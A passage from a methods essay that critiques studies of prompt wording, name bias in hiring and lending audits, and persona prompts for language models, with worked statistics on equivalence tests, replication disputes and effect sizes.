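The shift on 3 September is more puzzling. It affected several Claude and GPT models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the researchers had requested a dated version. Two competing companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, so a change in the researchers' own software is a plausible explanation. The researchers also switched to a different Perplexity model that day. Cen and colleagues do not identify a cause. Testers should record changes to their own software as well as to the model.

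These shifts were small but could mislead a tester. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical reply to a question about vote shares began "It's not possible to accurately predict" before 3 September and "I apologize, but I cannot predict" afterwards. A program that detects refusals by searching for "I cannot" would count only the later reply. If a tester had run the neutral prompts in August and the polite ones in October, politeness would have appeared to cause more refusals. Running both versions in the same period, in random order, prevents this.

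A finding applies to a particular version of a model and loses much of its practical value when people stop using that version. It may not hold for the next version. For example, some differences in how models treat job applicants with different names have reversed from one generation of models to the next.

Models available at the same time can also respond differently to the same changes in a prompt. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (2026), Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each mark 153 undergraduate essays using 27 prompts. The prompts varied in how fully they gave the marking criteria, what they said about the usual spread of marks, and how they told the model to reach a mark. The researchers measured how far each prompt's marks were from the human ones. For Gemini, the detail of the criteria explained 57%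 of the variation between prompts. For GPT, the method of reaching a mark explained 35%. For Claude, the method explained 32% and the information on spread explained 24%.

The marking criteria ought to affect the marks, so they are not superficial features. The percentages are also imprecise, with an interval of 8% to 60% for GPT. The researchers call the sensitivity model-specific because some features were significant for one model and not for another, but they did not test whether the models differed. Bertrand and Mullainathan made the same mistake about résumé quality. The conclusion is plausible, particularly for Gemini, but it needs a direct test.

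Corsi and colleagues also report that the best and worst set-ups at each university differed by about 4 to 5 points in typical error. At all three universities, the best and worst results came from different models, so this gap does not measure the effect of the prompt alone.

Findings may go out of date sooner if the prompts are vague. Yang, Shi and colleagues found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that prompts with unstated requirements were twice as likely to perform worse after a change of model or wording. A model can often infer what the user left out, but its successor may infer something different.

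### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A test can give a non-significant result because there is no effect, or because it is too imprecise to detect one. To claim that a feature makes no meaningful difference, a tester needs an equivalence test.

The tester first sets a limit, such as the 2 percentage points in the politeness plan. The tester then checks whether they can reject both a true effect of +2 points or more and one of −2 points or less, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% because it leaves out 5% at each end, matching the 5% level of each test.

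Here are four hypothetical results, in percentage points.

| Estimate | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.8 to 1.8 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | −3 to 4 | No | No |
| 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3.0 | 1.5 to 4.5 | Yes | No |

The top two studies have the same estimate, and neither is significant. The one with an interval of −0.8 to 1.8 has a standard error of about 0.8 points and can reject a gain of 2 points or more (p = 0.03). The one with an interval of −3 to 4 has a standard error of about 2.1 points and can't reject such a gain (p = 0.24), so its result is compatible with both a useful improvement and a harmful drop. The third study found an effect that is probably real but too small to matter.

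The tester has to set the limit before seeing the data. With a limit of 5 points, the interval from −3 to 4 would pass as well.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting an effect of the same size. In the earlier calculation, detecting a 2-point effect took about 143 wordings. Under the same assumptions, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 157 if the true average effect is zero.

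Even then, the conclusion applies only to the average. Under the same assumptions, about 69% of individual phrases would raise or lower accuracy by more than 2 points.

### A null result on loan applications

The lending part of AgentFairBench shows how to interpret a null result without an equivalence test. Morla and colleagues varied the names on 12 invented loan applications. Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B decided whether to approve each loan and chose one of five interest-rate tiers. The researchers tested each model with five prompts, and none of the ten tests found a significant difference between the six groups of names.

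They then simulated how often such a test would detect a real effect. They measured the effect as d, the shift in one group's scores divided by the standard deviation of the model's scores across repeats of the same application. With three repeats of each application, as in most of Haiku's tests, the chance of detecting an effect was 92% for d = 0.8 and 48% for d = 0.5. With two repeats, as in Llama's tests, it was 77% and 33%. The null result is therefore evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

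The 92% overstates the evidence against a large effect. Haiku approved 94% of the borderline applications, so its approval decisions had little room to differ between groups. Llama approved 56%, which left more room, but its tests had only two repeats. In two of Llama's five tests, each application got the same score on every repeat, so d cannot be calculated.

A lender would also want to know how large the effect is in practical terms, but d measures it only relative to the model's own noise. An equivalence test with a limit set in interest-rate tiers would be more informative. For a future study, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 applications with three repeats each, which would detect an effect of d = 0.5 about 97% of the time.

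### How a replicator's choices can hide an effect

In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) argue that replicators can produce a null result through their choices, just as original researchers can produce a significant one. They call the motivated pursuit of null results "null hacking". Replicators have an incentive to do it because overturning a well-known finding attracts more attention than confirming it.

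Their example is a dispute over a small change of wording. In 2011, Bryan and other colleagues reported that survey questions about "being a voter" raised turnout more than questions about "voting". A team led by Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber found no such effect in 2016. Bryan's side objected that the new test took place during primary elections, nearly half of them uncontested, when being a voter would mean little to people. Gerber's team repeated the test in more prominent elections and reported no effect again in 2018.

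Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data from that second attempt. Gerber's team had entered 120 control variables, including people's voting records in 15 earlier elections, and many of these overlapped heavily. The software dropped 25 of them. With the other 95, about 7% of participants unduly influenced the estimate, whereas none did in simpler analyses.

Bryan and colleagues then ran 1,200 specifications, including ones with the same controls. The median estimate was a gain of 2.9 points, and only 3.4% of shuffled datasets produced as many significant results. In every part of the data they examined, the specifications with the 95 controls gave much lower estimates than any others.

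They also criticised Gerber's team for surveying people from three days before the election until the polls closed without excluding those who had already voted. In Houston, people had cast 39% of all votes before the study began. Among people surveyed one or two days before the election, the median gain was 4.2 points, and 216 of 218 specifications were significant.

That result is less convincing because an algorithm had selected the two-day window from the same data. The original experiments used only the day before the election and early on election morning. A simple comparison for the day before alone gave a gain of 5.8 points (one-sided p = 0.036). A one-sided test counts only gains as evidence, which is defensible when a published finding predicts the direction, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

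Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) responded with another experiment in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*. They surveyed 2,219 registered voters the day before the 2016 presidential election, preregistered the analysis and excluded people who had voted by post in 2014. Turnout was 75.9% after questions about being a voter, 78.5% after questions about voting, and 77.8% after unrelated questions about shopping. The table compares all the results.

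| Study | Election | People compared | Effect of "voter" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2011 | California, 2008 | 88 | +14 points |
| Original, 2011 | New Jersey, 2009 | 214 | +11 |
| Gerber's team, 2016 | Primaries in three states, 2014 | 4,468 | −1 |
| Gerber's team, 2018 | Three states and Houston, 2015 | 3,078 | −2 |
| Bryan and colleagues' reanalysis | Same data | Varies | +2.9 (median) |
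| Gerber and colleagues, 2020 | Seven states, 2016 | 1,678 | −2.6 |

The last estimate has a standard error of 2.0 points, so its 95% interval is about −6.6 to 1.4. This excludes the original gains and the 2.9 and 4.2 points from the reanalysis. Bryan's side could reply that the contest was close in only three of the seven states. In those states the interval is about −5 to 6.5 points, which includes a gain of 4.2. But the largest original effect came from California, where nobody expected a close presidential race in 2008.

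The new result is strong evidence that the wording does not raise turnout by more than about a point. The paper's title slightly overstates the result. The interval includes a drop of several points, so the result would fail an equivalence test with a 2-point limit.

Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026), in *Big if true*, also doubt the original finding. They note that efforts to raise turnout usually add between zero and four points, so if the finding were true, the changed phrase might be the most powerful method ever found. A small study can easily produce an exaggerated estimate. If the 88 Californians were split evenly, only a difference of at least about 13 points could have reached significance. Gelman and colleagues add that Gerber's team did not directly answer all the criticisms of its 2018 analysis. The criticism of the 95 controls still seems right, even though the later experiment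 is evidence against the effect.

Someone who replicates a prompt study has similar freedom in choosing the test. Questions that the model almost always answers correctly leave little room for improvement, and a forced choice can hide a small shift in the model's answers. Preregistration doesn't prevent this, because a replicator can register an insensitive test.

It helps to include a positive control, a change that should definitely have an effect, and check that the test detects it. Morla and colleagues planted a large artificial bias in their data and their method found it, although this does not show that it would find a small one. Bryan and colleagues suggest that replicators agree on a plan with the original researchers and put any remaining disagreements into a specification curve. They also want original researchers to state the conditions under which an effect should appear. Doing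 this before anyone attempts a replication prevents researchers from inventing new conditions to explain a failure.

### What to report

Other people can repeat or criticise a prompt study only if they know what the researcher did. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) notes that researchers in that field rarely report systematically how they wrote, refined and evaluated their prompts. A useful report of a prompt experiment would include the following.

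| What to report | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| Every prompt in full, including system prompts and worked examples | Repeat the test and look for confounds |
| Rejected wordings and their results | Judge how much the researcher selected |
| Exact model versions, settings and dates of all runs | Know which model the finding concerns and check for drift |
| Raw outputs | Score the replies in another way |
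| Refusals, cut-off replies, unreadable answers and exclusions in each condition | Check whether the scoring created the effect |
| The result for each wording, and the variation between wordings | Judge whether the effect would extend to new wordings |

Researchers can easily lose track of which model version they tested. Morla and colleagues' software recorded the exact name of the Haiku model in June, but the different software they used in August recorded only "Haiku". Submissions to their public leaderboard must now include the full model name and the date of access.

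*Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) warns that readers can't assess bias unless researchers say which data they discarded or replaced, and why.

*ODD+LLM* (2026), a reporting scheme for simulations in which language models play the people, also has researchers report the number of repeats, the unit over which they calculated variation, and whether they tested other forms of the prompt. Important settings belong in a prominent place. In a trial of the scheme on a published study, two settings differed from the original because the correct values were easy to miss in the supplementary materials.

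Crainic and colleagues proposed a Prompt Specification Reporting Standard alongside their specification curve for prompts. They varied six choices in their multiverse analysis, and their abstract says that researchers leave these same six undisclosed. A researcher who published full prompts and settings would disclose all six, but could still leave out the rejected wordings, the dates of the runs and the number of replies that failed in each condition.

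## How well findings about names in prompts hold up

Names are a good test case for these standards because economists have run the same experiment on employers. A tester can compare a model's response to a name with employers' responses.

### The human benchmark

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) describe the experiment that most model studies now copy. In a preregistered study, they sent 83,643 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one applicant with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

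The gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero because companies that favoured men offset companies that favoured women, but its standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points.

Kline and colleagues also checked whether individual first names mattered among applicants of the same race and sex. They found no significant differences and concluded that the names mainly conveyed race and gender. But with only about 1,100 applications per first name, the test could easily have missed differences of about one percentage point.

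### The same test on 14 models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 language models play a hiring manager. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The profiles in a pair differed only in first name and surname. Each model saw one candidate at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

A pair is discordant if the model says yes to one candidate and no to the other. Only these pairs affect the gap. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 of them, choosing the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Its gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either name. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even, and this split is more than 13 standard errors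 away.

In the table, a positive gap favours White names.

| Model | Gap (points) | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | No |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | Only before correction |
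| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | Only before correction |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | Yes |

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023. All 13 later models leaned towards Black names, nine of them significantly before correction for multiple comparisons. Seven of the nine remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 models, which requires a p-value below 0.0036. The other two are Grok 4.1 Fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.041). Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

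Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap exceeds the human one, which they give as 1.6 percentage points. But the main result in the original study is 2.1 points, which is practically equal to the model's gap. (The 1.6 may come from a regression in that study, where it is the gap for men under 40 with no degree or club memberships.) Equal gaps in percentage points don't imply equal bias here, because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, while employers contacted 24%.

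### How much of this to believe

The study has enough pairs to detect gaps of half a point, and each candidate serves as their own control. The confidence intervals allow for the four pairs that share a job posting, so chance variation between postings can't explain the larger gaps.

However, the intervals don't account for the choice of names. The lists have roughly 40 first names for each race, so each name appears in hundreds of pairs. If the true share of yeses varied among names of the same race with a standard deviation of 2 points, that alone would add about 0.45 points to the standard error of the gap, and gaps smaller than about 0.9 points would no longer be significant. The five largest gaps in the table, including those of GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, would still be significant.

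The prompt is a bigger weakness, because all the results come from one wording. Keita and colleagues cite an earlier study of hiring emails in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 prompt templates. The prompt also forces the model to choose a one-word answer, which can exaggerate small shifts in borderline cases. Gao and colleagues switched off the reasoning step in GPT-5.4-mini, so its result may not apply to an employer who leaves reasoning on.

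GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although the jobs were the same and the candidates were similar. No other model tested on both differed by more than 9 percentage points. Until someone explains this gap, GPT-oss-120b's results deserve less weight.

Gao and colleagues describe their main finding as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that it may have been caused by changes in alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. But their 2023 generation contains only one model, and they did not compare versions of a model with and without this training. They also suggest that one mechanism affects both the race and gender gaps, because the gaps are correlated across models. In their published figures, the correlation is about 0.31 for the 13 models tested on both, but it falls to about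 −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so it depends on one model, as the pattern among the Saint cities depended on St. Louis.

It is reasonable to conclude that, with this prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the White names and several later models favoured the Black ones. The study does not show that models in general now favour Black applicants, or why the direction changed.

### No average gap, but unstable decisions

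GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest racial gap in the table, but it produced more discordant pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo. Its decision differed between the two names in 1,775 pairs, or about one candidate in 14. These differences favored Black and White names almost equally often, so they largely cancelled out in the average. An individual applicant could still have lost an interview because of their name.

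The name may not have caused all of those changes. Some would probably occur if the model saw the same name twice, since temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Others might occur with any change of name, including from one White name to another. Gao and colleagues ran neither comparison, so the discordant pairs don't show how often race was the reason decisions differed.

*Bias in the Tails* does include repeats with the same name. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, with names from eight groups defined by race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing the applicant's fit for the job. The average tone differed between groups by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

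The researchers then looked for unusually large changes in the assessing sentence, such as a shift from describing what an applicant could do to describing what they had done. They set the threshold so that only 5% of same-name repeats exceeded it. Name swaps exceeded it noticeably more than 5% of the time in the three open models, but hardly more than that in GPT-4o-mini. Between 72% and 88% of the applications with a large change after a name swap also had one when the name stayed the same. Swapping the name therefore mostly affected applications whose summaries were already unstable. An employer could find many of these cases by running each application twice, without knowing the applicant's race.

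Two models then scored the applicants from 1 to 10. When they read the résumés directly, their average scores differed between the groups. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the assessing sentence from each summary, its average scores did not differ significantly between groups. But for 57% of applications, the eight versions did not all get the same score, and for 14% the scores differed by at least 2 points. With a pass mark of 6, one version passed and the other failed in 8.8% of comparisons between two versions of the same application, compared with 5.6% when GPT-4o-mini read the résumés.

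The summaries almost never contained the applicant's name, so the judge was reacting to differences in wording. Eight scores will also span a wider range than two even if names have no effect, so a fair comparison would set the 57% against the result from eight repeats with the same name.

Keita and colleagues found similar instability in job recommendations. GPT-4o-mini's top-five lists for the male and female versions of a résumé had only about half their job titles in common. Two lists for an identical prompt overlapped just as little, so the low overlap between the male and female lists isn't evidence of bias by itself. The identical-prompt check covered only eight résumés.

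### AgentFairBench and the trouble with six groups

Morla and colleagues made a related mistake in an early draft, then corrected it. They compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six groups of names with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of bias. But six random numbers usually span a wider range than two. If the scores are normally distributed and names have no effect, the ratio will average 2.25, so chance accounts for nearly all of the result.

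In the final version, they compared the spread with that of six random draws from the model's own noise. They also ran a permutation test, shuffling the six groups of names within each applicant. Four of the 34 tests were significant after correction. All four were in hiring, and in each, White men's names scored lowest, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. This direction matches that of the later models in Gao and colleagues' study, but it was not consistent across all the tests. In one that narrowly missed significance, Claude Haiku gave its lowest scores to Black men's names, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 4.54 points.

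To see whether one unusual name was responsible for the result, Morla and colleagues dropped each of the 30 names in turn. In hiring, the largest change in the average spread was 3.29 points, when they removed Allison Schroeder from one of Haiku's tests. They conclude that no single name accounts for the result. This supports the finding about the spread, but they did not recalculate the gap between White men's names and the others. Each group also has only five names, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a group from the effects of its particular names.

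### Salaries and the words around the name

In Keita and colleagues' study, five models, each playing two kinds of recruiter, gave the male versions of the résumés higher salaries in all ten combinations, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The gap stayed positive in all 48 specifications, but these changed only how the researchers selected, capped and averaged the salaries, so they could not remove the confound from the descriptive phrases.

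In a further experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models, the researchers combined each set of phrases with both the male and the female name, title and pronouns. The phrases usually associated with men raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and recruiter, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four.

GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four. When it played the regular recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns changed its estimate by −$329, with an interval from −$690 to +$20. The $899 gap between its male and female versions therefore probably came from phrases such as "technical lead" rather than from names like Emily and Ryan. For the other three models in that role, the name, title and pronouns added $911 to $1,208 to the male applicant's estimate, so some gender effect remains when the phrases are the same.

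The racial differences are harder to interpret. When the models played the regular recruiter, 16 to 19 of the 30 comparisons were significant for three of them, five for Mistral and none for Llama. Asian versions tended to get the highest salaries, and White and Native American versions the lowest. Each racial group also had its own sentence about affiliations, so the name was not the only difference. When the researchers asked four models to identify the applicants' race, the models recognised only 8% of the White versions, and for most of the rest they answered that they couldn't tell. The low salaries for White versions are therefore unlikely to be a response to the applicants' being White.

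### Direction and cause

Strong evidence shows that changing a name can change a model's output. Large paired tests have found average gaps of one to three percentage points in some models, well beyond chance for the prompt tested. There is also good evidence that individual decisions can change when the name does, although much of this instability also appears when the name stays the same.

Models have not consistently favoured one group across studies. Gao and colleagues' later models are part of the evidence for this, and Keita and colleagues cite two other studies. In one, by Karvonen and Marks in 2025, models given realistic hiring prompts favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points. In the other, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. In Keita and colleagues' own study, models suggested higher salaries for men. These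 results don't necessarily conflict, because a model could prefer to interview women and still suggest lower pay for them.

Some careful tests find no significant average difference between names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) chose its main comparison, between Black and White names in hiring, before collecting data, and found no significant effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered test by Vohra and Ravikiran in which the applications differed only by name. None of its 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Asking for a rating instead of a ranking had effects comparable in size to those of the names. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten models, and found that the tests generally gave different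 results for which models were most biased.

A forced choice between names is particularly easy to misread. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked small models which of two first names better fitted sentences such as one about a 45th birthday. They report that all the models preferred White names, but in their main analysis only three did, and two showed the opposite preference. The order of the options had a much larger effect than race. Models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second.

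The evidence that race causes the differences is weak. Every study here that varied names also varied what they suggest about class, age and familiarity, and none matched the names on tokens for each model. Race could still be the cause in some of them, but to show that, a tester would need to find the same gap with new names, new wordings and a different kind of cue. The comparison of cues by Tonneau and colleagues suggests that the gap will often change direction. An employer who uses one of these models has less need to know the cause, because an applicant who loses an interview over a name is treated unfairly whichever association caused it.

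## How well findings about personas hold up

People use persona prompts for three purposes. Some hope that an expert role, such as "You are a physicist", will make a model more accurate. Others want to change its style, values or apparent personality. Social scientists give a model the age, sex or politics of a survey respondent and hope it will answer as similar people would.

These uses need different tests. In a factual quiz, an expert role is a superficial feature, because the right answer is the same whoever gives it. A persona meant to change the model's manner is an instruction, so a change in manner shows only that the model followed it. Answers given under a demographic persona have to match what real people in that group say.

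### Expert roles and accuracy

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found no reliable gain over prompts without a role. Their models are now old, but *Playing Pretend* (2025), a report in the Wharton School's Prompting Science series, found much the same with six later models and graduate-level questions. Expert personas generally made no significant difference to accuracy, even when the expertise matched the subject. Personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often lowered it.

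A role might still help in one set-up, and a tester who tries enough roles will always find a winner. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested whether the winner stays the same when the set-up changes. They gave five small open models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 41 conditions: 12 occupations, 27 social identities, "a human" and no persona at all. They used 48 settings, which combined four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures.

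With the same persona, accuracy in two randomly chosen settings differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point in the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-7B, and by 6.6 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Question format contributed more to these differences than persona wording or temperature did. The best and worst personas also changed between a setting picked for its stability and one picked for its instability. These two settings differ in temperature, persona wording and question format, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. Even if 41 personas were equally good, some would score highest and lowest in each setting by chance, and which ones did would keep changing. A ranking from one setting is therefore poor evidence that one persona is better than another.

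One of their figures is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that is usually right can still miss many questions at least once. Of the questions Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly in at least one setting with a given persona, it missed 53% in at least one other setting. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly in each of 48 independent settings has only a 9% chance of getting it right in all of them.

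Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, avoided the problem of wording by leaving the prompt unchanged. They identified neurons associated with the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), then strengthened or suppressed them to create a high and a low version of each trait, for ten conditions in total.

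In four models with seven to nine billion parameters, all ten steering conditions raised the average score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 points and lowered the average score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. High and low extraversion both improved instruction following, so extraversion can't explain the gain they share. Interfering with the neurons probably caused it. Steering an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would test this, but Chen and colleagues compared their conditions only with an unsteered model. The gaps between high and low versions are better evidence about the traits. High openness beat low openness by 11 points on average, and high extraversion beat low extraversion by 10.

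They also propose choosing a persona for each question by looking up which ones had solved a similar question before. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, this method scored 79%, compared with 54% for the best single option. However, the method got credit if any of the suggested personas solved the question, while the single option had one try. If five personas each had an independent 50% chance of solving a question, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. On three of the six tests, including MuSR, the "best single option" scored exactly the same as the model with no steering.

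### How a 4-point difference became a large effect

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) make much bigger claims in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*. They gave five models prompts that described a personality with a string of adjectives, then ran standard tests. The prompt for low conscientiousness tells the model to answer as someone "extremely lazy", "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless", among other things. They also varied the tone of the prompt, the order of the adjectives, the closing text and the random sampling to check that the results did not depend on one wording.

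Comparing high with low conscientiousness, they report standardised effects of 1.78 on MMLU (general knowledge), 2.16 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 2.47 on everyday moral questions from a test called ETHICS. By convention, psychologists call anything above 0.8 large. The measure is Cohen's d:

d = (average score with high conscientiousness − average score with low conscientiousness) / s

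How to interpret d depends on what s, the standard deviation, measures. In a typical psychology experiment, s describes how much individual people differ, so a d of 2 means the two groups hardly overlap. Fitz and colleagues instead pooled the prompt variants and random seeds and used the spread among benchmark averages. An average over hundreds or thousands of questions varies little between runs, so s is small and d is large.

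Suppose one prompt scores 84.5%, 84.6% and 84.7% in three runs, and another scores 84.3%, 84.4% and 84.5%. The averages differ by 0.2 points and the standard deviation is 0.1, so Cohen's d is 2. Nobody using the model would notice the difference. Scores on a longer test would vary less between runs, so d would rise even though the model's behaviour was the same.

The next table gives the raw scores behind some of the published effects. The last column shows each difference divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, √(p(1 − p)), pooled over the two conditions. The differences were calculated from unrounded scores.

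| Test | High | Low | Difference (points) | Published d | d from individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.2% | 82.2% | 4.0 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.9% | 66.5% | 13.5 | 2.10 | 0.31 |
| ETHICS, everyday morality | 69.2% | 54.9% | 14.3 | 2.29 | 0.30 |
| ETHICS, duties | 67.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 84.9% | 82.3% | 2.6 | 1.22 | 0.07 |
| Gives up its answer when challenged | 29.3% | 76.1% | −46.8 | −2.14 | −1.06 |

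The published values of d can't be used to rank these effects by size. The biology difference is about half the size of the difference on duties, but its d is nearly three times as large. TruthfulQA and the test of giving up an answer have almost the same d, although one difference is 13.5 percentage points and the other is 46.8. Percentage points are much easier to interpret, and by that measure several of the effects are still substantial.

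The paper also gives two versions of the MMLU result. In the text, d is 1.78, calculated from scores of 84.6% and 70.0%, a gap of 14.6 points, while the table in the same appendix has a d of 0.95 and a gap of 4.0 points. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Averaging over models hides a good deal as well. These are the scores for each model with the main version of the prompt.

| Model | MMLU: no persona | High | Low | TruthfulQA: no persona | High | Low |
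|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.6% | 84.5% | 67.8% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.8% | 76.5% | 69.8% | 71.5% | 72.5% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 61.6% | 58.9% | 49.6% | 51.8% | 50.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.0% | 88.5% | 86.3% | 77.2% | 75.2% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.4% | 88.8% | 88.3% | 78.1% | 76.7% | 72.9% |

A highly conscientious persona did not raise any model's MMLU score. The large gaps come from the careless persona, which lowered GPT-4.1's MMLU score by about 17 points and DeepSeek-V3's by about 1.

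### Trait or instruction?

A model that performs badly after being told to answer like a careless person may just be following the instruction. The same problem arose with Ron, the minimalist engineer whose description mentioned short code. Other personas in this study have similar confounds. The adjectives for high and low openness include "extremely intelligent" and "extremely unintelligent", respectively, and those for low agreeableness include "extremely immoral", which is close to an instruction to fail an ethics test.

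One result from Fitz and colleagues is hard to explain by personality. Prompting GPT-4.1 to have low conscientiousness lowered its scores to 67.8% on MMLU and 44.4% on TruthfulQA, but adding low agreeableness and high neuroticism raised them again, to 84.1% and 80.9%. If a careless disposition had caused the drop, adding unkindness and anxiety should not have reversed it. The extra adjectives may have drawn the model's attention away from the instruction to be careless.

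The other pattern appears with the "medium" prompts, which describe someone neither high nor low on a trait and so work like an accidental placebo. They raised the TruthfulQA score for all five traits in all five models, by between 1.1 and 10.1 points. Neutral levels of neuroticism and openness have little in common except how the prompts express them. The shared phrasing is therefore a more likely cause than any of the traits, perhaps because a noncommittal description makes a model more cautious about popular myths.

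Scoring could also account for part of the drop in accuracy. With the careless persona, GPT-4.1 got 38.7% on the everyday moral questions, which is worse than guessing because each question has two possible answers. Either the model was giving wrong answers on purpose or the scoring program could not read many of its replies, as happened with the intoxication prompts. The tables don't show which, because they give accuracy without counts of unreadable replies.

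### Personality questionnaires

Personas clearly change how a model describes itself. On a five-point questionnaire, GPT-4.1 scored 5.0 for conscientiousness after the high-conscientiousness prompt and 1.1 after the low one, compared with 4.05 without a persona. This is a useful check that the model received the description, but it is nearly circular, because a model told that it is "extremely disorganized" will naturally answer that it doesn't get its chores done right away.

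In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave open models two standard personality questionnaires at temperature zero, with the questions in 250 random orders. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, ratings varied between orders with a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on the five-point scale.

The models answered the questions one at a time with the earlier questions and answers still in context, so reordering the questions changed the conversation before each one. Without that history, reordering made no difference. The 0.3 also measures variation in answers to single questions, not in trait scores, which average about nine answers each. If those answers varied independently, a trait score's standard deviation would be only about 0.1, though it may be higher because each answer can influence later ones.

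Personas had consistent average effects even though the models' answers were unstable. Compared with the same models acting as an ordinary assistant, models playing a teacher or a Buddhist monk scored lower on undesirable traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, while models playing people with an antisocial or schizophrenic profile scored higher (p < 0.001 in both cases). A tester can correctly identify the direction of a persona's effect with a noisy questionnaire if the persona is strong and there are enough questions.

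Turning on reasoning made the ratings more variable in the model families tested, including Claude. The researchers had expected it to make the ratings more consistent. But the models ran at a temperature of 0.6 both with and without reasoning, so the extra randomly sampled tokens in the reasoning should add some variability.

### The persona against the rest of the prompt

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, compared the size of a persona's effect with that of incidental wording. They took five personas and wrote five versions each of the persona's description, the instruction, the questionnaire item and the option labels (1 to 5, A to E, and so on). They ran all 3,125 combinations for each item on 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

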